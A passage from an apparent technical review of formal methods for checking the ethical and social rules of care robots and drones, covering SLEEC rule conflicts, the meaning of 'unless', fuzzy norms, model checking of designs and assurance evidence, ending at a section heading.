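The ALMI robot has only three rules, and each looks sensible by itself. But in some situations the robot cannot obey all three, and one rule delays help for an unconscious person. Rule writers easily miss such faults, because a fault may appear only when two unlikely events happen a minute apart. SLEEC rules are precise enough to translate into mathematics, so software can search for these faults systematically. It can prove that no course of action satisfies two rules at once, whereas testing can only fail to find one that does.

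### Four kinds of fault

The definitions of these faults use *traces*. A trace is a record of events, their times and the values of the measures at those times. In one trace for the ALMI robot, a smoke alarm sounds at noon and the robot calls for help a minute later. A rule set accepts some traces and excludes others. The table gives definitions adapted from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), with examples from the ALMI rules.

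| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The robot can reach a situation, without having broken any rule, in which everything it could do next breaks one | R2 demands an emergency call while R3 forbids it |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not let the robot do anything new | An extra rule that requires a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, when R2 already requires one within two |
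| Insufficiency | The rules accept a trace that people want to prevent | A user who is busy at mealtime never hears about the meal, because R1 then requires only a postponement |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules exclude every trace in which the robot does something people want | R3 stops the robot from promptly calling help for a user who cannot answer |

Some conflicts arise whenever a rule applies. If a new rule banned emergency calls for three minutes after a smoke alarm, every alarm would force the robot to break either that rule or R2. Feng and colleagues call this a *vacuous* conflict. A *situational* conflict, such as the one between R2 and R3, arises only in particular circumstances and is easier to overlook.

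Software can find conflicts and redundancy from the rules alone. To check whether the rules are insufficient or over-restrictive, it also needs someone to write down the behaviour that people fear or want, respectively. It will not report a problem, such as a missed meal, that nobody thought to include.

### Checking rules in pairs

One of the two main methods compares rules two at a time. SLEEC-TK, which Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt (2024) describe in *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification*, translates each rule into a *process* in tock-CSP. Tock-CSP is a timed version of Communicating Sequential Processes, a notation for systems whose parts run at the same time. A process specifies which events can happen next, and an event called *tock* marks each unit of time. If a tock is one second, the process for R2 waits for a smoke alarm and then allows at most 120 tocks before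 an emergency call. The process for R3's ban lets 240 tocks pass without a call.

To compare two rules, the software runs their processes together, so that any event they share must occur in both at once. A program called FDR then explores every state the pair can reach. The rules conflict if FDR finds a state in which nothing can happen, or in which time can pass but no other event can ever occur.

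*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firefighting drone with two conflicting rules. One rule sends the drone home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is cooler than 25 degrees. The other forbids it to go home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR found a trace in which the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the first rule requires the drone to go home while the second still forbids it.

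The method skips pairs of rules that have no events in common. R1 is about meals and shares no events with the other ALMI rules, so R2 and R3 are the only pair to check.

The check can also report conflicts that many people would not recognise. In another example, a drone has a critically low battery and a person is nearby. One rule requires the drone to go home and another requires it to sound its alarm. The drone could presumably do both, but the check reports a conflict because each rule's process blocks the other events the rule mentions while waiting for its own response. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, several events can happen at the same moment, so a drone that did both would obey both rules.

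### Checking the whole set

LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that Feng and colleagues built, examines all the rules together. It translates them into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there exists". With times in minutes, the relevant parts of R2 and R3 become roughly:

- For every smoke alarm at time s, there is an emergency call at some time c with s ≤ c ≤ s + 2.
- For every fall at time f to which the user's response is not assent, there is no emergency call at any time c with f ≤ c ≤ f + 4.

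A program called a satisfiability checker then looks for a collection of events that makes all the statements true. Most of the faults in the table reduce to a search of this kind with one extra statement:

- For redundancy, the tool removes a rule and adds the statement that the robot breaks it. If no trace fits, the other rules already guarantee it.
- For over-restrictiveness, the tool adds the behaviour that people want. If no trace fits, the rules prevent it.
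- For insufficiency, the tool adds the behaviour that people fear. Here the rules are at fault if a trace *does* fit.

Situational conflicts need a more elaborate translation, since the tool has to hold past events fixed and show that no future works.

Checking the whole set of rules matters because rules can combine to impose a limit that no single rule imposes. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. Together, these rules require it to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, even if people want it to stay for at least 30.

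Two rules can together make a third redundant even when neither does so alone. Suppose a robot must signal immediately when a dressed user asks for open curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of the signal. A third rule that requires it to open them within 30 minutes of the request adds nothing. Checking the rules only in pairs would miss this redundancy.

When no trace fits, the satisfiability checker produces a proof, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* describes how the tool turns it into a readable diagnosis that highlights the cause. Participants in Getir Yaman and colleagues' study asked for this sort of explanation. They also valued seeing problems one pair of rules at a time, because a large set can be overwhelming. A team could reasonably use both methods.

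### A fall and a fire

Suppose the ALMI robot's user falls at noon and does not agree to a call. R3 forbids the robot from calling emergency support until 12:04. If the smoke alarm then sounds, R2 requires a call within two minutes.

| Smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by | R3's ban lasts until | Can the robot obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 12:02 | 12:04 | No |
| 12:01 | 12:03 | 12:04 | No |
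| 12:02 | 12:04 | 12:04 | No, because the ban includes its last instant |
| 12:02:30 | 12:04:30 | 12:04 | Yes, if it calls in the last 30 seconds |
| 12:04:30 | 12:06:30 | 12:04 | Yes |

If the alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, the robot has from *a* to *a* + 2 to make the call. The ban covers all of this time when *a* + 2 ≤ 4, so the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes.

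Calinescu and colleagues give different figures for this conflict. In their prose, they give the ban as three minutes instead of four and say the rules conflict if the alarm sounds at any time in the three minutes after the fall. That is wrong for either length, because an alarm after two and a half minutes leaves the robot time to call. With a three-minute ban, the robot would be unable to obey both rules only if the alarm sounded in the first minute.

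They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This works if the user falls before the alarm sounds, because R2's two minutes then always outlast the ban. But it can fail if the alarm sounds first. Say the alarm sounds at noon, so the robot must call by 12:02. If it hasn't called when the user falls at 12:01:30 and refuses a call, the ban lasts until 12:02:30, and the robot must miss its deadline or break the ban. The drone's conflict has the same form, with the duty coming before the ban. By the definitions both tools use, R2 still conflicts with the shortened ban.

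Shortening the ban further would not remove the conflict, since even a ten-second ban could cover the last ten seconds before R2's deadline. A robot that always called as soon as it detected smoke would avoid the problem, but R2 does not require this. The better repair is probably to lift R3's ban whenever there is a smoke alarm. Calinescu and colleagues later describe a similar fix, a guardrail in the robot's software that gives R2 priority during a fire. This may well protect the user, but the rules that the stakeholders would read and approve do not include that priority.

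The shorter ban also affects people who fall when there is no fire. R3 requires the robot to respect a refusal for four minutes, but the shortened rule guarantees only one minute to someone who has slipped, is unhurt and firmly declines help. An exception for smoke would have kept the full four minutes for that person.

### A user who cannot answer

R3 has another fault that does not involve a fire. An unconscious user cannot assent, so `humanAssents` is false, just as it would be if the user had refused, and the robot must not call for four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues classify this as over-restrictiveness because it prevents the robot from doing its job. They say the robot can never call for an unresponsive person on the floor, but strictly, R3 forbids the call only for those four minutes. After that, it neither forbids nor requires one.

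LEGOS-SLEEC can't detect this from the word `humanAssents`, which it treats as a symbol that is either true or false. Someone has to specify that the robot should be able to help unresponsive people, and that such people do not assent. Once they have, finding a fitting trace is easy.

The repaired rule, R3', combines Calinescu and colleagues' two changes. It still requires a call to emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, with the exception `unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive) then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute`.

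| The user… | R3 | R3' |
|---|---|---|
| agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| responds but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

R3' needs a new capability from the robot. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that it could ask "Are you okay?" and use machine learning to detect a response. The repair is only as good as this detector. If it counts a groan as a response, the robot will not call an ambulance for someone who is barely conscious. If the user is deaf and misses the question, the robot may call an unwanted ambulance. The well-formedness check finds neither problem, because it takes the value of `userResponsive` as correct.

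Neither version lets the user change their mind. In both formal definitions, the robot reads the measures when the rule starts, and the ban runs for its full length. A user who says "no" and then, 20 seconds later, "actually, please call" still has to wait. Adding that situation to the list of wanted behaviours would expose the fault in R3' as well.

### Two meanings of "unless"

Ordinary English allows two readings of a rule with several defeaters. For example, a shop notice might say, "We open at nine, unless it is Sunday, in which case we open at eleven, unless it is Christmas Day, in which case we are closed." If Christmas falls on a Tuesday, almost everyone would expect the shop to be closed, but the notice can also mean that the shop closes for Christmas only if it falls on a Sunday. People choose the sensible reading because they know about Christmas, whereas software needs a fixed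 rule for which reading to use.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, interpret "A unless B" as meaning only "if not B, then A". They reject the reading that exactly one of A and B is true. If Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome, she might still attend remotely from Rome. In their interpretation, the phrase "in which case" adds what should happen if B is true.

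With two exceptions, the meaning depends on where the brackets go. Troquard and colleagues choose:

when C₀ then (O₀ unless C₁ in which case (O₁ unless C₂ in which case O₂))

This gives the chain, or nested, reading. In a footnote they mention the alternative of grouping from the left:

when C₀ then ((O₀ unless C₁ in which case O₁) unless C₂ in which case O₂)

This amounts to the other reading, in which the outermost true defeater wins. Getir Yaman and colleagues build it into their translation to tock-CSP, which tests the last defeater first. When C₀ is true, the readings compare as follows:

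| C₁ | C₂ | Nested reading | Outermost true defeater wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | O₀ | O₀ |
| true | false | O₁ | O₁ |
| **false** | **true** | **O₀** | **O₂** |
| true | true | O₂ | O₂ |

The two readings differ only when the second defeater holds and the first does not, but that case can be the one that matters. De Sanctis and colleagues use the nested reading in SLEEC@run.time, including for the rule about breaks between exercises at their rehabilitation centre. By default, the robot shows the patient the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them; if it has already encouraged them, it asks what they would like to do; and if exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

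Suppose a patient completes every repetition but hurts a knee doing so. On the nested reading, the condition about too few repetitions is false, so the later conditions do not count and the robot shows the next exercise. If the outermost true defeater takes precedence, the robot alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues say that they ordered the conditions to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and that the robot's ordinary programming should handle severe problems. But they also describe the last exception as covering *any* physical problem during the exercises, and their formal rule does not cover every such problem.

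The other reading also has awkward results. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' study of a dressing robot, one rule requires the robot to call support within a minute of a user's fall, `unless not assentToSupportCalls`, `unless emergency`. They explain that the robot needs the user's assent if there is no emergency. In an emergency, the robot should presumably call support with or without the user's assent.

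| Does the user assent? | Emergency? | Apparent intention | Nested reading | Outermost true defeater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Call | Call | Call |
| No | No | Do not call | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| Yes | Yes | Call | Call | **Nothing required** |
| No | Yes | Call | **Nothing required** | **Nothing required** |

Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' own reading, an emergency cancels the duty to call even for a user who wants help. The nested reading handles that user correctly, but not one who refuses. Neither reading forbids a call after a refusal, because a defeater without a response only cancels the rule. The rule's writers probably expected the second "unless" to cancel the first and restore the duty to call, a meaning that neither semantics provides.

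It is safer to write the duty with a single exception: `unless ((not assentToSupportCalls) and (not emergency))`. The duty then applies in every emergency on either reading. R3' combines two conditions in the same way. Getir Yaman and colleagues' language also allows curly brackets to show which response a defeater modifies, so rule writers who want the nested reading can make it explicit.

*SLEECinFRET* (Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard, 2026) extends Getir Yaman and colleagues' syntax but gives it the nested meaning, so the same rule can have different meanings in the two tools.

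Rules without deadlines cause a similar problem. Getir Yaman and colleagues have one drone rule that requires an alarm within two seconds and another that requires it with no time limit. They treat the rule with no limit as weaker and therefore redundant. Feng and colleagues treat a missing limit as zero, so the response must be immediate and the two-second rule becomes the redundant one. If a team deleted the rule its tool marks as redundant, the drone would have two seconds to raise the alarm under the first definition but would have to raise it immediately under the second.

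### Vague words and fuzzy norms

A rule may also contain words with no sharp boundary, such as "highly distressed". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose evaluating such conditions with *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. They apply it to the rule about whether a robot should open the curtains for an undressed user.

Assadi and Inverardi begin by replacing "unless" with "if… else if… else". The curtain rule then becomes clear: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, keep them closed; otherwise, open them. Their general template is less safe because it puts the rule's original trigger first and the exceptions after "else if". Filled in literally for R3, it would make the robot call whenever a person was on the floor, without checking whether they had refused. The curtain example avoids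 this because Assadi and Inverardi rewrote its conditions.

The robot then estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It works out how far each reading counts as low, medium or high (or, for age, young, middle-aged or old). A set of rules connects each combination to low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The final score is an average:

score = Σ wᵢDᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

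where Dᵢ is the distress value from rule i and wᵢ is how well the readings match that rule. In the worked example, the score is 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold at 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

They justify the threshold by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6, but their formula does not guarantee this. If only medium and high distress contribute, a score of 0.635 means that medium distress has 55% of the weight and high distress 45% (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). High distress would outweigh medium only above 0.65.

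More basically, these readings may not measure distress at all. A calm user with a fever may score higher than a miserable one whose medication slows the heart. Four readings with three levels each give 81 combinations, and someone has to decide how much distress each one indicates. Fuzzy logic makes those judgements explicit and lets the distress score change gradually with the readings. This improves on leaving "highly distressed" undefined, but it does not ensure that the judgements are correct. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with this single example and do not compare its scores with how any real person felt.

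### What the tools have found

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested their method with five experts, whose fields included law, ethics, psychology and engineering. The experts wrote rules for two robots, and the researchers added some of their own.

| Robot | Rules at the start | Conflicts found | Redundancies found | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | 17 | 8 pairs | 22 pairs | 9 |
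| Dressing robot | 21 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

The experts accepted every reported problem as genuine, but not all the problems were ethical disagreements. The dressing robot's conflicts arose largely because different experts had written the same rule with different names for the robot's capabilities. The drone could do so little that the experts wrote similar rules for it, which caused many of its redundancies. Cleaning up such duplication is useful, but easier than deciding whether privacy should give way to safety.

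The checks were fast enough for use at the design stage. The dressing robot's 21 rules form 210 pairs, of which 49 needed checking. With the original deadlines, checking any of the rule sets took at most about 38 minutes. Checking time grew quickly when the researchers lengthened the deadlines, because each additional second adds states to explore. With deadlines eight times as long, the redundancy check on all 49 pairs did not finish within six hours. Counting in larger units of time would help, but the software did not yet do this.

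Feng and colleagues report a larger evaluation of LEGOS-SLEEC, covering nine case studies that ranged from care robots to drones that detect tree disease. Eight people, some technical and some not, wrote the 233 rules. The rule sets contained 62 well-formedness issues, or roughly one for every four rules, which suggests that such faults are common even when people try to write rules carefully. The total includes both harmless duplicates and faults that could hurt someone, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the rule sets were.

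SLEECinFRET adds SLEEC rules to FRET, a tool for managing the requirements of safety-critical systems. It checks whether rules are *realizable*, meaning that some system could obey them whatever its surroundings do. Realizability is stricter than logical consistency. R2 and R3 are logically consistent, since a robot can obey both on a day with no fall or fire, but no robot can obey both on every possible day.

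Mirani and colleagues demonstrate the check with a nursing-home robot that must not open a window in freezing weather but must open it when a dressed user asks. The tool found that these rules conflict when a dressed user asks on a freezing day. The rules passed after the researchers limited the duty to open the window to warmer weather. The tool also generated 13 test cases, and the researchers believe no earlier tool could generate tests for SLEEC rules. It does not yet check for redundancy or insufficiency, and the paper does not report a trial with rule writers.

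Language models may help with work that these tools leave to people. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, the 2024 paper by Feng, Marsso and others, uses them to suggest relationships between capabilities that rule writers take for granted. Such a relationship could be that an unresponsive person can't assent, or that two experts have used different names for the same action. Calinescu and colleagues also mention a 2025 tool by Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu in which a language model helps people understand and repair the problems that SLEEC-TK finds.

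This division of labour seems sensible because the formal tool can recheck any repair that a model generates. However, the tool treats the relationships as assumptions, so it can't check them in the same way. If a model generated a false relationship, such as that a fall and a smoke alarm never happen together, the analysis would miss the conflict between R2 and R3, which could still occur in the user's home.

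### Consistent rules can still be bad rules

Someone could change the deadline in R3' from four minutes to four hours without creating a conflict. The robot could obey the new rule, but an unconscious user might die before help arrived. Deleting all three ALMI rules would also remove every conflict. An insufficiency check would catch either change only if someone had already written down that leaving a person on the floor for hours is unacceptable.

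The tools also don't assess how a team removes a conflict. If a rule that protects a patient's privacy conflicts with one that saves staff time, deleting either rule will satisfy the check. Calinescu and colleagues' one-minute ban weakened a refusal in order to deal with fires, and the analysis didn't measure what the user lost. Even under the repaired window rules, the robot gives no explanation when a resident asks for fresh air on a cold day and it does nothing.

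An assurance case can include a successful check as evidence that the robot will not have to choose between its rules, as long as the rules mean the same thing in the tool and in the robot. Somebody still has to ask potential users how long they would want the robot to wait under R3'.

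## Proof about the design: does the system obey its rules?

A robot may break its rules even if the rules are consistent. Before building the robot, engineers can check whether it would follow them by describing its design precisely enough for software to examine everything the design allows.

### How model checking works

The main technique, *model checking*, needs a model and a property. The model is a simplified description of the design that lists the states the system can be in and the steps between them. The ALMI robot, for example, might be idle, fetching ingredients, asking the user a question or calling for help. The property is a precise statement about the system's behaviour, for example that the robot always calls for help within four minutes of a fall if the user assents.

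A program called a model checker follows every possible step from the model's initial state and from each new state it reaches. It records the states it has visited, so the search of a finite model eventually ends even though the robot could run for years. If the program finds a sequence of steps that breaks the property, it prints that sequence, called a *counterexample*. If it finishes without finding one, it has proved that the model has the property. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, emphasise that the check covers all the model's possible executions, whereas staging a thousand falls tests only those thousand cases.

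The difficulty is again the number of states, which doubles with each yes-or-no fact in the model and grows with longer deadlines. Engineers call this *state explosion*. They avoid it by leaving details out of the model, but the proof then does not cover those details.

### Comparing a RoboChart design with a SLEEC rule

RoboChart is a diagram notation for robot control software. Its boxes represent states, and its arrows represent transitions, which can have triggers and conditions. The program RoboTool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the timed notation that SLEEC-TK uses for rules. The model checker FDR can then compare the translated diagram with the rules.

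Getir Yaman and colleagues define a design as conforming to a rule if the rule allows every trace the design can produce, after removing the events that the rule does not mention. Clock ticks are always kept. For R3, this removes every event about meals and ingredients, so R3 does not restrict how the design handles them.

In tock-CSP, reading a measure is an event, like sounding an alarm, so an ordinary comparison would require the design to take the same readings as the rule. Calinescu and colleagues point out that engineers need not build a mechanism for reading the temperature just because a rule has a temperature threshold, since the robot may get this information in some other way. The adapted comparison therefore accepts readings in any order and allows extra ones, but the values must match. If the values did not have to match, a robot that called for help after the user said "no"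 might pass the check for R3, because the rule allows the same call when the user says "yes".

The comparison detects a late response only if the rule has a deadline. R1 requires the robot to postpone the reminder if the user is busy but sets no deadline. Under Getir Yaman and colleagues' definitions, a design that took hours to schedule the new reminder would still conform.

### An emergency call that comes too late

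Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the check with a flawed design for the ALMI robot, in which the engineers have accidentally given the current task priority over emergencies. The tool compares the design with R3 and finds this counterexample, in which each tick of the clock is one minute:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | It is mealtime, the user is not busy, and the robot announces the meal |
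| 0 | The robot starts to fetch ingredients, then detects the user on the floor |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The robot establishes that the user assents and calls emergency support |

The user agrees to a call, so R3 requires the robot to make one within four minutes, but it takes five. Calinescu and colleagues describe the fault as the robot finishing its current task first, although in this trace it gives up on the ingredients after three minutes and calls two minutes later. If it gave up on them immediately and the rest took the same time, it would meet the deadline. The engineers would still have to rerun the check, because the new design might fail in another situation.

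They could also make the design pass by changing R3's deadline to six minutes. The tool would accept this, so whoever approved the original deadline should have to approve the new one.

The example uses the original R3, which treats an unconscious user as not having assented. A robot that immediately called an ambulance for an unconscious user would fail this check, while one that waited more than four minutes would pass. Engineers who verify a design before correcting its rules may therefore reject the better robot.

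### The drone and the dressing robot

Getir Yaman and colleagues applied the conformance check to their firefighting drone and dressing robot, using the rules that remained after removing conflicts and redundancies.

| Robot | Remaining rules | Rules considered for the design | Rules broken | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting drone | 9 | 2 | 1 | 14 seconds |
| Dressing robot | 16 | 5 | 1 | 863 seconds, for four rules |

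These times are short enough for design work, although the researchers used a server with two terabytes of memory and fairly simple models.

The drone broke a rule about what to do when its battery becomes critical. It should fly home, unless a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set limit, in which case it should sound its alarm. The design made the drone check for people while recording, but not again when the battery ran low, so it could fly home without warning someone near a fire. An engineer could easily miss this mistake because the design does include a check for people.

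The dressing robot's failure is harder to interpret. Under one rule, if the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to agree with the user on another attempt. If they don't agree, it must call support, provided the user assents. The engineers also required the robot to call support within a minute of a fall. In the counterexample, the user falls and assents to a call, but then abandons dressing. The formal version of the rule forbids the call during those two minutes, so the robot cannot meet its one-minute deadline.

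The translation again blocks a rule's other events while the rule waits for a response, so this rule can delay help after a fall, which few people would expect from reading it in English. A domain expert nevertheless agreed that one minute was too strict, and the researchers relaxed the deadline. This may have been a mistake, because another of the robot's rules, as printed, also requires a call within a minute of a fall if the user assents and there is no emergency. The relaxed design could break that rule instead. Getir Yaman and colleagues do not report checking the revised design.

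In the same counterexample, the robot starts to dress a user who has just fallen, in a room at −2°C. The tool does not flag this, presumably because nobody wrote a rule against it.

The researchers considered only 7 of the 25 remaining rules because the others mention events that the designs do not include, partly because the experts had been encouraged to imagine future capabilities. The researchers reason that a rule will never apply to a robot that cannot detect its trigger, but the event behind that trigger can still happen. If the ALMI design had no smoke-alarm event, for example, the check would leave out R2, and the robot could "obey all relevant rules" while ignoring a fire. A report of a successful check should therefore list the excluded rules and explain who decided that the robot could do without them.

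### Earlier proofs about ethical choices

Researchers verified ethical decisions before SLEEC rules existed. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) studied a *rational agent*, a program that makes decisions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They gave it an ethical policy and proved that it chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

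In an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, the same group describes an uncrewed aircraft whose brakes fail on a runway. A planner suggests three routes and marks the ethical concerns that each might violate. The concerns have ranks, and a higher rank means a worse violation:

| Route | What the aircraft might hit or damage | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself and the runway lights | 1 and 2 |
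| Turn right | Itself and a member of staff | 1 and 3 |
| Continue straight on | An aircraft with people aboard | 4 |

The agent compares the worst violations first, so it turns left, even though that route violates more concerns than going straight on. The agent relies on the planner to mark the routes correctly, and in this prototype the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand. If the planner had overlooked the runway lights and the member of staff, the agent could not have distinguished the left route from the right one, but the proof would still have been valid.

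The program printed in the paper gives these four concerns the opposite ranks, with 1 for hitting the other aircraft and 4 for damaging its own. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would go straight on. The reversal is probably a misprint, since the agent reportedly turned left, but it illustrates a limit of the proof. An agent that followed the reversed policy would still choose the "most ethical" plan according to that policy.

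Dennis and Fisher later distinguished two kinds of property that help with this problem. The first is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, and the second is that it makes the right choice in particular scenarios, which tests the theory and its settings. In the 2016 work, for example, an aircraft had to choose an emergency landing site from an empty field, a field containing people, a field with power lines and an empty road. The researchers checked every combination of available sites to confirm, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it could not use the empty field. A similar check on the runway would have exposed the reversed ranks.

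Dennis and Fisher also describe a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. Its program correctly applied the *principle of double effect*, which forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The developers had given lighting a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. People needed light to leave, so switching on the lights counted as a bad effect used as a means to saving them, and the principle ruled it out.

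Each part of the smart home's model looked sensible, and Dennis and Fisher think many stakeholders would have approved it. They conclude that a model still needs verification after stakeholders approve it. A check that the home always evacuates people in a fire, day or night, is easy to state and would reveal the problem. But someone has to think of the scenario and know the right answer, which is often impossible in a real dilemma. The home's developers could not even agree on how to repair the model.

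This work later expanded from plans to predicted consequences. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield considered a robot with a "governor" that assesses its options and removes the less ethical ones. In a later project that Dennis and Fisher describe, a robot had to intercept a person walking towards danger, and its governor ranked the possible actions by Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The model checker tried every ranking of two or three actions under each law. It proved, for instance, that the robot would endanger itself only if every alternative broke a more important law. The researchers chose Asimov's laws as a test case and did not claim that the laws were good ethics.

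*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes where such proofs could fit into official approval. It divides an autonomous system into three layers. A *reactions* layer controls movement, as an autopilot does; a *rules* layer follows regulations in normal situations; and a *principles* layer decides what to do when the rules do not fit. SLEEC rules would mostly belong in the rules layer, and the runway agent's ethical policy in the principles layer. The paper illustrates its roadmap with examples from seven fields but does not prove anything about a particular system.

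It warns that an air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, so regulators also need to specify how much traffic the system must handle. Similarly, a care robot that never detected a fall would never break R3. A team should verify both that the robot obeys its rules and that it can do its job.

The SLEEC work adds deadlines and "unless" clauses to this earlier research, and Getir Yaman and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. The SLEEC check covers what a design does and when, while the proofs about rational agents also cover why the agent chooses an action. Fisher and colleagues consider the agent's reasons important for certification, because a car that speeds to avoid an accident differs from one that speeds because it is mistaken about the limit.

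### Turning a proof into evidence

A proof helps an assurance case only if readers can tell which claim it supports and whether it still applies to the current design. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate much of this record-keeping:

1. An engineer takes a requirement from the assurance case and rewrites it using a template in restricted English.
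2. Software turns the result into a formal statement.
3. A verification tool checks the statement against the RoboChart design. FDR handles sequences and deadlines, PRISM handles probabilities, and the theorem prover Isabelle can handle some designs that are unsuitable for a model checker.
4. Software attaches the result to the right claim in the assurance case and replaces any older result.

The software attaches failed verification results as well as successful ones, so if a design change makes a claim false, the claim does not keep its old evidence. An engineer has to retrieve the counterexample from the verification tool because the software does not attach it.

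Yan and colleagues tried this on a mail robot, a painting robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that unscrews laptop screens. Their requirements all concern safety or correct operation, not ethics. R3 would only partly fit their deadline template, because the template has places for a trigger, a time limit and a response but not for an "unless" clause. A team could instead use the SLEEC conformance check and attach its result in the same way.

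Apart from verification, the automated steps take less than a second for each robot. Rewriting a requirement takes an engineer 5 to 10 minutes, but saves 3 to 10 minutes of writing formal statements and 1 or 2 minutes of updating the assurance case. By these estimates, the method may save little time at first, but much more when the design changes and the team has to repeat every check.

The mail robot also shows why a result of "true" needs careful reading. One requirement is that the robot's probability of running out of power must be below 0.5 at each of eight offices. PRISM confirmed this for all eight, in a model with 643,972 states. But a robot that was certain to run out of power, and equally likely to do so at any office, would also pass, because its probability at each one would be only 0.125. Another requirement is that the robot has at least one path on which it does not get stuck,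 which would hold even if it got stuck on every other path. Neither proof gives much support to the claim at the top of the case, that the robot will deliver the mail.

The painting robot's requirements are better in this respect. For example, its voltage must follow the chosen setting during normal operation. The team also checked that the software can reach normal operation, since otherwise a controller that never started properly might meet the requirement.

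If the ALMI team used a proof about R3 in an assurance case, the claim it directly supported should be one like "version 12 of the design obeys R3". The context would need to give the exact rule, the reading of "unless" and the length of a clock tick. The claim that the robot respects the user's wishes would need further evidence.

### From a correct model to a well-behaved robot

Several things can go wrong between a verified model and the robot in someone's home, most obviously perception. In the model, `HumanOnFloor` is an event that simply occurs, but a real robot has to recognise a person on the floor, perhaps behind a sofa. If its detector misses 5% of falls, the robot will fail to respond to them even if its design obeys R3 perfectly. Other measures, such as the user's distress, are harder still to estimate, and a proof about the curtain rule assumes the robot's estimate is correct.

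Engineers can include such errors in a probabilistic model, and Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the SLEEC language. The result would then be the probability that the system obeys the rule, which is more realistic. But the error rates have to come from tests in conditions that resemble the user's home.

Learned components cause a deeper problem because nobody has written down what they will do in every situation. Engineers can keep them outside the verified part. For example, a neural network can report a fall while a conventional program decides how to respond. This works reasonably well for R3, but less well if a learned system also makes the decisions. Getir Yaman and colleagues accept that engineers cannot fully verify a robot in advance if it keeps learning after deployment. Fisher and colleagues add that current certification often assumes engineers can identify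 a fixed list of hazards beforehand, which is unrealistic for such a robot.

The model also simplifies time. With one-minute ticks, a call made four ticks after a fall could come three to five minutes after it, depending on when the fall happened between ticks. A design could pass the check and still miss the real deadline by almost a minute. One-second ticks reduce the possible error to a second, but they give the model checker many more states to search. Calinescu and colleagues describe a related difficulty with consent, which people may need to renew only after days or weeks, while the robot processes sensor readings in fractions of a second. Engineers have to decide how long consent lasts, and a proof that uses the wrong duration will not reveal the mistake.

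The program on the robot may also differ from the model. A programmer might misread the diagram, or fix an urgent bug in the code without updating the diagram. Calinescu and colleagues address this by using existing tools to generate the code automatically from the verified model. This removes many opportunities for human error and is probably the best reply. But it depends on a correct code generator, and it does not cover everything. In the dressing robot's design, for example, the robot's platform provides the operation for making a support call. The model includes a deadline for the call but cannot ensure that the call connects.

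Dennis and Fisher's tools also reduce the distance between model and code, by checking the agent's program itself. The researchers still have to model the agent's surroundings. In the Asimov example, they supplied every possible ranking of the available actions, so the check covered all the information the governor could receive about those actions. The check does not show whether the robot would rank a real action correctly.

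Runtime checks can catch some of the remaining errors. If the robot is still fetching ingredients three minutes after a fall, a guardrail could interrupt it, whether the delay comes from a coding mistake or a slow motor. But if the guardrail uses the same faulty fall detector as the robot, it will miss the same falls. Adding a guardrail also changes the robot's behaviour, so a proof about a model without one may not apply. The team would need to include the guardrail in the model and repeat the proof whenever someone changes the guardrail.

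## Experiments: enforcing ethical rules on a running robot

Researchers can test a guardrail by running it and recording what the robot does. They have done so since about 2009, using simulated drones, small laboratory robots, a humanoid robot and, often, the game Pac-Man. Some of these tests produced perfect scores, but working out what the scores measure takes some care.

### Governors and consequence engines

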